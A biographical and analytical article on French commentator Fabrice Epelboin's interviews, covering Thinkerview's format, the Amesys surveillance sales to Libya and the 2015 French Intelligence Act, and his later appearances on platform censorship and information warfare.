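# Fabrice Epelboin's long-form interviews on surveillance, digital power and artificial intelligence

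## Epelboin's career and the programmes that interviewed him

Fabrice Epelboin is a French internet entrepreneur and former journalist who has taught at Sciences Po, the institute of political studies in Paris. He comments on state surveillance, social networks and the politics of technology, and more recently on artificial intelligence. Much of that commentary is in long-form interviews, meaning conversations or debates long enough for a guest to develop an argument. One venue is Thinkerview, a YouTube channel whose interviewer never appears on screen.

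Epelboin's credibility as a guest comes more from practical experience than from scholarship. He has worked for web agencies, published a technology site and co-founded a security company. Several of these jobs are hard to date because the evidence is mostly short, undated biographies from conferences and news sites.

### From web agencies to Yogosha

Epelboin started as an editor in the 1990s, worked on one of the first French CD-ROMs and moved to the internet in 1994. According to Open World Forum's *Fabrice Epelboin*, a speaker profile for a technology conference, he was then a strategic planner at the web agency Babel@stal and worked on business, trading and banking sites. In 1999 he joined another agency, Owendo, and played an important part in its stock market listing. He also founded the site Prizzo.com and the consultancy Yades. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so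 the assessment of his role at Owendo is probably his own.

At the time of the conference, Epelboin was editor and publisher of ReadWriteWeb France, the French edition of a technology blog. He was also advising companies on internet strategy and setting up Bixmix, a start-up incubator whose plans were not yet public. The profile lists his conference session for 30 September but doesn't include the year.

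His next documented role is as an investigator for the French news site Reflets, mentioned in the introduction to Theatrum Belli's undated interview *Internet, pouvoir et libertés* ("Internet, power and liberties"). By then he was also teaching courses at Sciences Po. The introduction lists his specialities as the effect of surveillance technology on how the world is governed, and information warfare, in which states or groups use true or false information to weaken an opponent or steer its public opinion.

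OuiShare Fest's *Fabrice Epelboin*, another speaker profile, calls him a former journalist. It says he teaches at Sciences Po about the social and political impact of technologies and about internet subcultures. It also says he "recently" co-founded Yogosha, a bug bounty platform, which it describes as Uber meets information security. Yogosha connects companies with outside hackers, who are paid for reporting security flaws they find in the companies' systems. The profile is on the website of the festival's 2014 edition, but someone could have updated it later, so 2014 is only a rough date for the company's founding.

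It is unclear which of these roles Epelboin still holds. In June 2026 *Fabrice Epelboin*, his author page on the French news site Atlantico, still listed him as teaching at Sciences Po and as co-founder of Yogosha. This is weak evidence, because author biographies can go out of date and a co-founder remains a co-founder after leaving the company. His exact rank at Sciences Po is also unclear. English-language writers sometimes call him a professor, while French descriptions say only that he "gives courses" there or is an *enseignant* (teacher).

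### How a Thinkerview interview works

Thinkerview launched around the start of 2013 and publishes only interviews. The guest sits in a plain grey chair while the interviewer, a former hacker known as Sky, asks questions from off camera. The channel posts the conversations unedited. *Searching for Sky*, Vescera's 2023 essay on the ethics of the channel, puts their average length at about two hours. Some run far longer. The left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon was still answering questions after nearly five hours.

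The channel's description of itself repeatedly refers to a "community" that supports the programmes and proposes questions for Sky to ask. A guest therefore faces an unseen interviewer who speaks partly for anonymous people, and he cannot tell whose question he is answering.

Epelboin has defended this arrangement. He told the magazine Marianne, in remarks that Vescera quotes, that he had known Sky for years and had never asked for his last name. He called it "a typical hacker's habit", a way "to not put anyone else in danger". Vescera is less comfortable with it. Journalists in repressive states hide their names for good reason, but France, despite its recent police violence against reporters, is not usually considered one, and an anonymous interviewer escapes the scrutiny that he applies to others. The remark to Marianne also shows that Epelboin and Sky were acquaintances, which anyone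 watching a conversation between them should know.

The channel grew quickly during the Yellow Vest protests, the movement against fuel taxes that began in France in 2018. Le Monde reported a rise from 200,000 to 310,000 subscribers that year, and by 2023 there were more than 1.1 million. The interviews have also become longer. By 30 November 2018 the channel had posted 126 of them, lasting between 16 and 140 minutes. TheTVDB's *Season 12* (2024), a user-maintained list, has ten episodes up to mid-March 2024, averaging 138 minutes. The five episodes in TheTVDB's *Season 14* (2026), which runs to 5 February, average 170 minutes. The podcast directory Rephonic's *Thinkerview* listed 404 episodes in 2026, though the podcast feed may not match the YouTube channel exactly.

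### Testing ideas, or repairing reputations

The 2018 figures come from *Hacktivism and Alternative Journalism*, a study of whether Thinkerview amounts to a new kind of journalism, published by the academic publisher IGI Global. Hacktivism here means hacker culture in the broad sense of sharing information and pushing for transparency, and does not imply crime.

The study mainly uses critical discourse analysis, which examines the words of an exchange together with its context and the social position of the speakers. It also uses conversational analysis, which examines how the exchange unfolds, and scenography, an idea from the theatre. The study therefore analyses the grey chair, the hidden questioner, and how the channel announces an interview and prepares the guest, because these shape how an audience hears what follows.

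The study's finding about reputation is directly relevant to a guest like Epelboin. Guests arrive with what rhetoricians call a prior ethos, the image the audience already has of them. As they talk, they build a discursive ethos, the image their own words create. Thinkerview gives them up to two hours to do this, without cuts, and the questions cover their jobs, salaries, activism and political and philosophical backgrounds. A guest with a bad reputation can use that time to correct it. This finding concerns the channel in general and is not evidence that Epelboin had a bad reputation or tried to repair one.

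Thinkerview lists three aims on its website: to test ideas and arguments by finding their flaws and limits, to listen to points of view that get little media coverage, and to grasp the full complexity of current and future problems. A two-hour interview can in principle both challenge guests and give them time to explain neglected views, but in practice the channel seems to favour listening over challenging. Vescera observes that Sky rarely cuts guests off, and nobody checks facts during the conversation. In 2016 the Belgian essayist Michel Collon asserted on the channel that the CIA was training European followers of the Islamic State in camps with Saudi funding. He offered no proof and Sky did not ask for any.

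Since 2018 the channel's website has had a tool for flagging false or misleading statements. People who watch on YouTube or listen through Apple Podcasts, presumably most of the audience, do not see it.

Clément Parot of the public news service France Info has argued that the format lends undeserved credibility to some views. François Boulo, a spokesman for the Yellow Vests, took the opposite view when he was a guest, saying the channel came close to fulfilling the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's dream of democratising education and information. Many of the guests are respected academics and officials, which supports Boulo's view. But it doesn't answer Parot's objection, because the format leaves viewers to tell experts from cranks themselves.

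Critics have also asked about the channel's funding and politics. A volunteer team runs the channel, which says donations are its only regular income. Public records show that it also once received a €50,000 grant from France's national cultural service. Sky calls himself apolitical and says he spoils his ballot papers. In 2019, Le Monde described his ideology as "unclassifiable". The channel's guests have included a spokesman for the Russian state outlet Sputnik and the head of Russia Today's French branch, both before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

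*La redécouverte d'un ethos journalistique avec la chaîne YouTube Thinkerview* (2019) used critical discourse analysis to examine how the channel wins its viewers' loyalty. It describes them as a community of critical hackers, who gradually bring their own themes and practices to the handling of information. Epelboin has much in common with this audience, since he teaches internet subcultures and co-founded a marketplace for hackers.

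### Alone in the chair or on a panel

In a solo interview, only the interviewer can object, so any claim that Sky lets pass goes unchallenged. In a panel debate, opponents can answer at once, but this takes up time, and they are not always invited for their knowledge. Acrimed, a French media-criticism organisation, describes television debates as false contests with too many guests. It says producers want lively exchanges, so they keep inviting the same dependable performers, who will speak on any subject at any hour and are valued for their bluntness.

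Even a solo television interview can be very short. In May 2016, the historian Patrick Boucheron appeared on "28 minutes", a discussion programme on the channel Arte, to present his opening lecture at the Collège de France. He was to be the only guest for 12 minutes, with two interviewers, according to Collège de France's *ARTE* (2016). A two-hour Thinkerview interview is ten times as long. Thinkerview now sometimes books several guests at once, but the three guests in one January 2026 episode shared 212 minutes, or about 70 minutes each. Guests who appear together do not necessarily debate each other, and a list of names does not show whether they disagreed.

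A programme's format affects how much we can infer when nobody challenges a claim. In a solo interview, the interviewer may not have tested the claim at all, and on a crowded panel the presenter may only have moved on.

### The record of his appearances

The table lists some of Epelboin's appearances. One is a conference session and another is an interview of unknown length, so not every entry is clearly a long-form interview. Atlantico's written interviews are a separate category.

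| Appearance | Date | Length | Subject | Other guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open World Forum, conference session | 30 September, year not given | 90 minutes | "Datastream - My own private info" | None listed |
| Theatrum Belli, interview | Undated, while he was an investigator for Reflets | Not given | The internet, power and liberties | None listed |
| Atlantico, written interviews | 228 articles by June 2026 | Written, no running time | Various | Not listed |

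The table omits Thinkerview, although Epelboin has been a guest there. YouTube shows the date and running time of each video, and the channel also releases its interviews as an audio podcast, so readers can check the recordings for what he said and when. He does not appear in the partial episode lists for early 2024 and early 2026. The table also has no entries for the radio stations France Culture and Sud Radio, for "28 minutes" or for the debate programmes presented by Frédéric Taddeï, though he may have appeared on them. The only details available for the conference session are its title and time slot.

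Interview titles are poor evidence of what the guests argued. Thinkerview often phrases its titles as questions, such as "Où va la France ?" ("Where is France going?"), which show the intended topic but not the guest's answer.

Atlantico, which describes itself as a liberal-conservative outlet, can fill part of the gap. Its author page lists Epelboin as an interviewee, so the 228 articles are mostly his answers to an editor's questions rather than columns he chose to write. Unlike a long broadcast, these interviews cover topics the editor picks, usually from the week's news. The editor can also trim the answers before publication, and readers cannot hear Epelboin hesitate or change his mind. But a written interview has fixed wording and a date, so it is good evidence of what he told Atlantico on that day. Quotations from it should include the outlet's name and the date, so that nobody mistakes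 them for something he said on Thinkerview.

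## Interviews on state surveillance, up to 2015

The undated interview on Theatrum Belli, "Internet, pouvoir et libertés", is probably from 2011 or later, because Epelboin was an investigator for Reflets when it took place, and Reflets began reporting on exports of surveillance technology in February 2011. The interview's heading and introduction do not name the interviewer or show what Epelboin argued.

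Two shorter texts, neither of them a long-form interview, are better evidence of his arguments in these years. Both concern the French company Amesys. *France’s doubled fiber-optic networks suggest spying in Africa*, a news article by Hopkins for the Daily Dot, quotes him. It is undated, but it mentions PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013, and its euro-dollar conversion fits the exchange rate that summer. Epelboin himself wrote *Richard Stallman puts a foot in a surveillance society*, also undated, which Reflets published.

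Thinkerview covered similar subjects between July 2013 and June 2015. Its guests included Jérémie Zimmermann of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Éric Filiol, a cryptanalyst who had worked for the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service. Epelboin's name does not appear in any of the channel's 20 episode titles from those two years, though several titles don't include a guest's name.

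### What Amesys sold to Libya

In 2007 Amesys signed a contract to supply the Libyan government with technology to intercept and analyse communications, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, a summary of the court case. In October 2023 the French investigative site Mediapart reported that Amesys had developed the product, called Eagle, from 2006 at Muammar Gaddafi's request, and that it was the first system able to monitor the internet across a whole country.

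Such systems use deep packet inspection. Internet traffic travels in small packets, each with a header containing the sender's and recipient's addresses and a payload containing a fragment of an email, a chat or a web page. A router normally needs only the header to pass the packet on, but inspection equipment also examines the payload. It identifies the type of traffic, reassembles the fragments of a message, and can file the result under an email address or a keyword.

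In *From porn to cybersecurity passing by copyright*, Stalla-Bourdillon, Papadaki and Chown distinguish two depths of monitoring. The shallower one records metadata, such as which systems, and so potentially which people, communicate with each other, while the deeper one looks at the content. Encryption hides most content from monitoring equipment but leaves much of the metadata visible. Far less traffic was encrypted in 2007 than today.

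Governments can use this equipment to monitor one suspect or everybody, and Amesys offered both. Statewatch's *French firm Amesys, criticised for selling to Gaddafi's Libya* reported that a company presentation, released by WikiLeaks in 2011, advertised "lawful or massive interception". "Lawful interception" is the industry's ordinary term for tapping named targets, but "massive" is still an odd alternative to "lawful" in a sales document.

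### Who exposed the sale, and Epelboin's part

Reflets began trying to draw attention to sales of deep packet inspection technology to dictatorships as early as February 2011, Champagne wrote in *Reflets.info, french leading hack-journalism media, receives death threats*. He also reported that two unconnected sources had overheard the same warning, that the Reflets team and activists from the hacker collective Telecomix would "get killed" if the site kept investigating the technology, Syria or Libya. Reflets called its lawyer and filed a police report.

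The Wall Street Journal's August 2011 report was the larger breakthrough. *L’affaire Amesys* (2016), by FIDH, the human rights federation that later took Amesys to court, credits it with revealing the company's role. Amesys acknowledged the Libyan deal after that report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. In *Question écrite n° 122726*, the MP Christian Paul asked the foreign minister what part the French state had played in selling and using these "technological weapons". He cited "numerous observers", the French media and the Journal.

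Epelboin's contribution is harder to establish. He spoke to Hopkins on behalf of Reflets, using phrases such as "our observation" and "our guess". But Champagne's account of the investigation does not name him, and Hopkins attributes the one specific technical finding in his article, about a cable to Tripoli, to another Reflets writer, Kitetoa (Champagne's pen name). The evidence supports calling Epelboin a member of the team who explained its work to the foreign press, but not crediting him with uncovering the Libyan contract.

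### The court case

FIDH and the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a criminal complaint on 19 October 2011, accusing Amesys and its management of complicity in torture. The Paris prosecutor saw insufficient grounds for an investigation. An investigating judge opened one anyway in May 2012, and the Paris Court of Appeal let it proceed in January 2013. Five Libyan victims joined the case that month, and a sixth joined later.

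According to TRIAL International, the important evidence appeared only in March 2016, in dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services. The documents reportedly show that the regime used Amesys technology extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents. In mid-2021 the judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. On 21 November 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys and the executives and cancelled those against the employees. The charges are under investigation, and no court has found anyone guilty.

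The investigation was still open on 14 April 2025, thirteen and a half years after the complaint. The judges had appointed a technical expert, and the appeal court had ordered them to take some further steps they had refused. TRIAL International recorded no trial date.

### The "dual usage" argument

By the time he spoke to Hopkins, Epelboin had gone beyond the claim before the judges and thought France might be spying through the systems it exported. He said that wherever Reflets found an Eagle installation that France had sold to a dictatorship, it also found an Alcatel fibre-optic cable serving the country, and that the installations seemed "oversized" for their official purpose. Reflets said it had detected installations in Libya, Benin, Morocco and Qatar, and Kitetoa argued that the Tripoli cable had far more capacity than Libyan users could need. Epelboin concluded that the equipment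 probably had a "dual usage", letting the buyer watch its own population while French intelligence copied and analysed the same traffic.

He called this a guess, and it should be treated as one. Alcatel was one of the few companies that made undersea cables, so its cables also reached many countries that had never bought Eagle. The match between cable routes and Eagle installations means little without a comparison with those countries, and Epelboin did not offer Hopkins one. Spare capacity is also weak evidence, because cable owners build for decades of growth. Hopkins's article includes no response from Alcatel, from Amesys's parent company Bull or from the French government.

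Some facts make the guess more plausible. Hopkins reported, citing Reflets and other French publications, that French military intelligence had helped Amesys set up Eagle in Libya. According to Mediapart, Philippe Vannier, the company's former chair, spoke a decade later of contact with the DGSE "all the time", because Amesys was one of its big suppliers. So the company was close to French intelligence, but this doesn't show that Libyan traffic ended up in Paris. The torture case is unlikely to settle the question, since it concerns what Gaddafi's services did with the system.

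### Surveillance without explanation

Epelboin's article for Reflets is closer to the theme of power and liberties. It describes a stunt he helped plan at a barbecue in a hackerspace near Tunis. The next day Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, walked into Bull's Tunis office as "Saint IGNUcius", his comic religious persona.

Epelboin had political reasons for the stunt. Bull's equipment could intercept communications across a whole country, which gave any government that installed it a new power over its population. Epelboin counted Qatar, Gabon, Morocco and France among Bull's customers. Politicians in Tunisia, Morocco and France would not explain why the equipment was there, how they meant to use it, or what "respect of on-line human rights" would mean in practice. He concluded that they were imposing a "digital society model" on citizens who had never had a chance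 to discuss it. He thought most journalists understood the technology too poorly to force that discussion, so he and his friends turned to provocation.

This is a stronger argument than the one about dual usage because it does not depend on the existence of a secret programme. Even a government that never abused the system would owe the public an account of it. The claim of total silence is overstated for France, where Paul did ask about the matter in parliament. The article also shows Epelboin as an activist against a company that his own publication was investigating, so it is better evidence of his views than of Bull's conduct.

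### Was French surveillance legal?

Epelboin also told Hopkins that France's domestic surveillance was legal because nothing made it illegal. "France has no First or Fourth Amendment," he said, referring to the US constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. "So technically, these actions are all legal."

The premise is doubtful, because the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is part of French constitutional law, protects free expression, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds France, protects private life and correspondence. The inference has a deeper problem. A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but under the Convention a state needs a law that permits it to interfere with private life, so the lack of a law covering a programme counted against its legality.

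According to press reports from the same summer, at least one such programme existed. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' internet freedom, cited a June 2013 report in Le Monde that the DGSE was storing metadata on emails, calls, text messages and online activity on servers in Paris. The programme allegedly had no legal framework, whereas strict rules governed the domestic intelligence service's programme. In July 2015 Amnesty International described the services' existing practices as "until then illegal".

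Epelboin and Amnesty drew opposite conclusions from the same gap in the law. He was right that French law put few practical obstacles in the services' way, but Amnesty had the better argument on whether their practices were lawful.

### The Intelligence Act

According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the government wanted to make up for the lack of a coherent and complete legal framework for the intelligence services. Ministers adopted the bill on 19 March 2015. In its explanatory statement, the government promised to regulate surveillance techniques so as to strengthen individual liberties. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) quoted the statement in its *Avis sur le projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (2015).

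The fiercest dispute was over algorithms that opponents called "black boxes". The services would have this software installed on the networks of telecoms operators and online providers to scan connection data, such as who contacted which address and when, for patterns associated with terrorism. They would need further authorisation to identify anyone the software flagged.

Prime Minister Manuel Valls denied on 13 April that the bill set up police surveillance of the population. *Projet de loi renseignement* (2015), an argument sheet in support of the bill, likewise ruled out "generalised surveillance". It said the algorithms would read only connection data and promised political, administrative and judicial control.

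That defence depends on surveillance beginning only when an official learns someone's name, which happens to few people. To find unusual patterns, the software must scan ordinary ones too, so it scans the communications of everyone on the network. If mass surveillance includes scanning a whole population's communications, the algorithms qualify, even if officials learn few names. A low error rate could also affect many people. For example, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of 60 million people would produce 600,000 false alarms.

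Critics had wider objections. The Conseil national du numérique (2015), an official advisory body on digital policy, worried that laws increasing online surveillance were accumulating. Its vice-president, Valérie Peugeot, blamed "the illusory promise of a risk-free society". Amnesty objected to the accelerated parliamentary procedure and to purposes that went far beyond terrorism. *Une France mise sous surveillance* (2015), an opinion piece in Le Monde, demanded independent control of every measure, even in an emergency, and an effective remedy for people under surveillance.

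In *L'hypocrisie du refus des « boîtes noires » à l'époque des GAFA*, a diary entry on the site LinuxFr, benoar (2015) agreed that opponents of the bill had a point but called them hypocritical for having put up with similar profiling by private companies for years. This criticism anticipated a later debate about platforms.

The Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 23 July 2015, including the algorithms. It struck out an emergency procedure that would have let the intelligence services use some techniques without the prime minister's prior authorisation, finding it a clearly disproportionate intrusion on privacy. It also struck out the rules on international surveillance because parliament had left too much undefined. The ruling on the emergency procedure is hard to reconcile with Epelboin's description of a country without constitutional protection against intrusive searches.

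Félix Tréguer, a researcher and founding member of La Quadrature du Net, found it paradoxical that France ended up with clear and detailed rules authorising mass surveillance after Snowden's revelations had provoked protest against it. In his view, the Act legalised a practice that had been illegal.

Epelboin's documented remarks predate the bill and do not show whether he supported it. His complaint about official silence would be a reason to prefer a public law to secret practice. His view that everything was already legal implies that the Act changed less than Tréguer thought.

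### The legality claim ten years later

The Act created the CNCTR, a commission that reviews the services' requests to use surveillance techniques. In a retrospective on its first ten years, the CNCTR says that the techniques previously lacked such structured control. One chapter collects testimony from intelligence officials, among them Nicolas Lerner, on what the law has done for the services and "in particular" for the protection of their agents. If that means legal protection, it suggests that agents faced legal risk before 2015 because some of what they did was illegal.

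Epelboin's 2013 description is therefore out of date as a statement of law. France now has an explicit statute and a specialised watchdog, the CNCTR, so the government can no longer rely on the absence of a prohibition. *La surveillance dans tous ses états* (2025), published by the CNIL, the data protection authority, traces both the CNIL and the CNCTR to reactions against state surveillance.

Parliament made the surveillance algorithms permanent in 2021 and allowed them to analyse full web addresses, which can reveal what a person was reading and so come close to revealing the content of communications. In 2024 it extended their use, on a trial basis, from terrorism to foreign interference. The CNCTR produced a study of the algorithms that year. Epelboin's demand that governments explain their equipment has held up better than his legal claim, because the public can now read the rules but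 still cannot see which patterns the software looks for.

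## Interviews on platforms, geopolitics and artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Epelboin's arguments after 2016 are harder to document than his remarks on Amesys. Two interviews can be dated at least roughly: one that circulated in January 2025 and a debate on censorship posted in November 2026. The written records of both show who took part or how listeners reacted, but do not quote him, so they are not enough to summarize his views on platforms, information warfare or digital sovereignty.

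### The January 2025 interview

On 26 January 2025, a user called Rincevent recommended an interview in a thread on the French libertarian forum Liberaux.org. He wrote that one could be left-wing and still know enough to have no illusions about how social networks really work, apparently referring to Epelboin, whom the next replies discuss by name. He added that the interview's opening touched on corporate governance.

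The few responses were warm. cedric.org said he had followed Epelboin for 15 years and liked him more each time he spoke, and Rincevent called him fascinating and eye-opening. In February cedric.org returned to his own comment and wrote of a message that was 15 years old but forgotten. If he meant Epelboin's message, he thought the arguments had changed little since the Reflets years. Both commenters are pseudonymous fans, so their praise is weak evidence that Epelboin was right.

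Marlenus was more pointed about the content, writing that Epelboin "starts strong" by talking about the death of Noam Chomsky, the American linguist and political writer. Chomsky was alive in January 2025. False reports of his death had spread in June 2024, and his wife had denied them. If Epelboin presented the death as a fact, he was repeating a rumour that had been corrected seven months earlier. But he may have mentioned it as an example of a false rumour, and it isn't clear from Marlenus's one line which he did.

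Much of the thread's discussion that month was about Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had just announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme was biased. A user called Adrian replied with an extract from an article by Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. The article reviewed more than 100 of the false claims labelled by PolitiFact, one of Meta's partners. About 21% concerned politically sensitive subjects, and 45% were not political. The article also cited research in which American conservatives shared more links from false news sites, even when a bipartisan group of ordinary people decided what counted as false. Conservatives can therefore face more enforcement without any bias among the fact-checkers.

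Meta's labels reduced a post's reach without deleting the post. A Nieman Lab article described this as answering falsehood with more speech. That description fits the label, but demotion also lets a platform decide how many people see a lawful post, and its author may never notice. Another user, Rübezahl, was more worried about who makes the rules. He thought Zuckerberg had no backbone and would change course again as soon as a Democrat took office.

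### The November 2026 debate on censorship

AgoraVox's *Les nouveaux visages de la censure avec Fabrice Epelboin* (2026) is a listing, posted by a user on 28 November, for an episode of the debate programme "Bistro Libertés". The host, Éric Morillot, invited Epelboin to discuss "the new faces of censorship". The other guests were the influencer Greg Tabibian, the "citizen" journalist Jérémie Cohen, the journalist Didier Maïsto, and Nicolas Conquer, founder of the organisation Western Arc.

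The programme's introduction favours one side, describing freedom of expression as "a little more threatened" still. None of the guests is billed as a regulator, a platform employee or an academic who studies moderation. The guests may still have disagreed, but the line-up did not ensure that a specialist would challenge Epelboin.

"Bistro Libertés" has run for years on TV Libertés, a web channel of the French nationalist right. Epelboin, whom a libertarian fan apparently considers left-wing, has had a good deal of exposure on the right through his appearance on the show and his many interviews for the liberal-conservative Atlantico. These invitations are not evidence that he shares the outlets' politics. AgoraVox gives no explanation from him for accepting the "Bistro Libertés" invitation.

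State regulation of platforms was already an election issue. In August the Green presidential candidate Marine Tondelier had proposed threatening to ban X during the campaign if the platform interfered, according to Journal du Net's *Marine Tondelier propose de menacer d'interdire la plateforme X pendant la présidentielle* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, reacted angrily.

Such a ban would be much blunter than the European Union's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law that makes large platforms assess and reduce certain risks and lets regulators fine them. A ban would silence every French user of X, including those uninvolved in any interference, in the weeks when political speech matters most. Tondelier would presumably reply that a credible threat never has to be carried out. The Act has a less visible drawback, which is that it leaves many detailed choices about lawful content to the companies.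 In September 2024 Liber Pater, a user of the Liberaux.org thread, shared a Euronews report that YouTube would begin limiting European teenagers' access to fitness videos. According to the passage he quoted, the Act calls on technology companies to limit children's access to content that could harm their health or development.

### Information warfare and digital sovereignty

Epelboin has long been presented as a specialist in information warfare. Historians of the subject usually concentrate on states. An interview on the topic by Emmanuel Debono, editor of the magazine Le DDV, covers three turning points. The first is the Gulf War of 1991, with its precision-guided missiles and continuous satellite news. The second is the Iraq War, when the United States manipulated information on a large scale to pursue its interests outside the UN Security Council. The third is the period around the Russian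 elections of winter 2011–2012 and Xi Jinping's rise to power in China, which changed how authoritarian governments saw social networks. The historian David Colon, who teaches at Sciences Po, likewise focuses on states in his book *La Guerre de l'information* (2023).

A report by the Institut Nicod (2025), a cognitive science research centre in Paris, starts from the public instead. It treats disinformation as a fairly marginal part of a wider information crisis with deep social, institutional and material causes, and warns that a naive model of why people believe falsehoods can do harm. The two approaches are compatible, since a foreign state can exploit distrust that it did not create, but they lead to different priorities. Governments should concentrate on detecting and blocking hostile campaigns if these do most of the damage, but blocking them will achieve little if they mostly exploit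 existing weaknesses and those weaknesses remain.

Epelboin's documented remarks do not show him taking either side. In the Amesys affair, he suspected that France copied other countries' internet traffic, which is spying rather than an attempt to change opinion.

Those remarks also don't show what he thinks of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run and regulate its digital infrastructure without depending on foreign firms or states. In 2013 he was worried about equipment that France sold abroad, while the more recent French debate is largely about what France buys. Thomas Le Goff's article on the subject in *IA et société* (2026), an issue of the alumni review of the engineering school Télécom Paris, is about data centres and computing infrastructure. Putting a data centre in France solves only part of the problem. If an American company runs it, American courts can order the company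 to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are, and the advanced chips inside will probably be American-designed too.

None of these sources reports Epelboin's views on artificial intelligence in relation to surveillance, propaganda, jobs, concentrated power or loss of human control. They also don't show that he has addressed alignment, which is whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.
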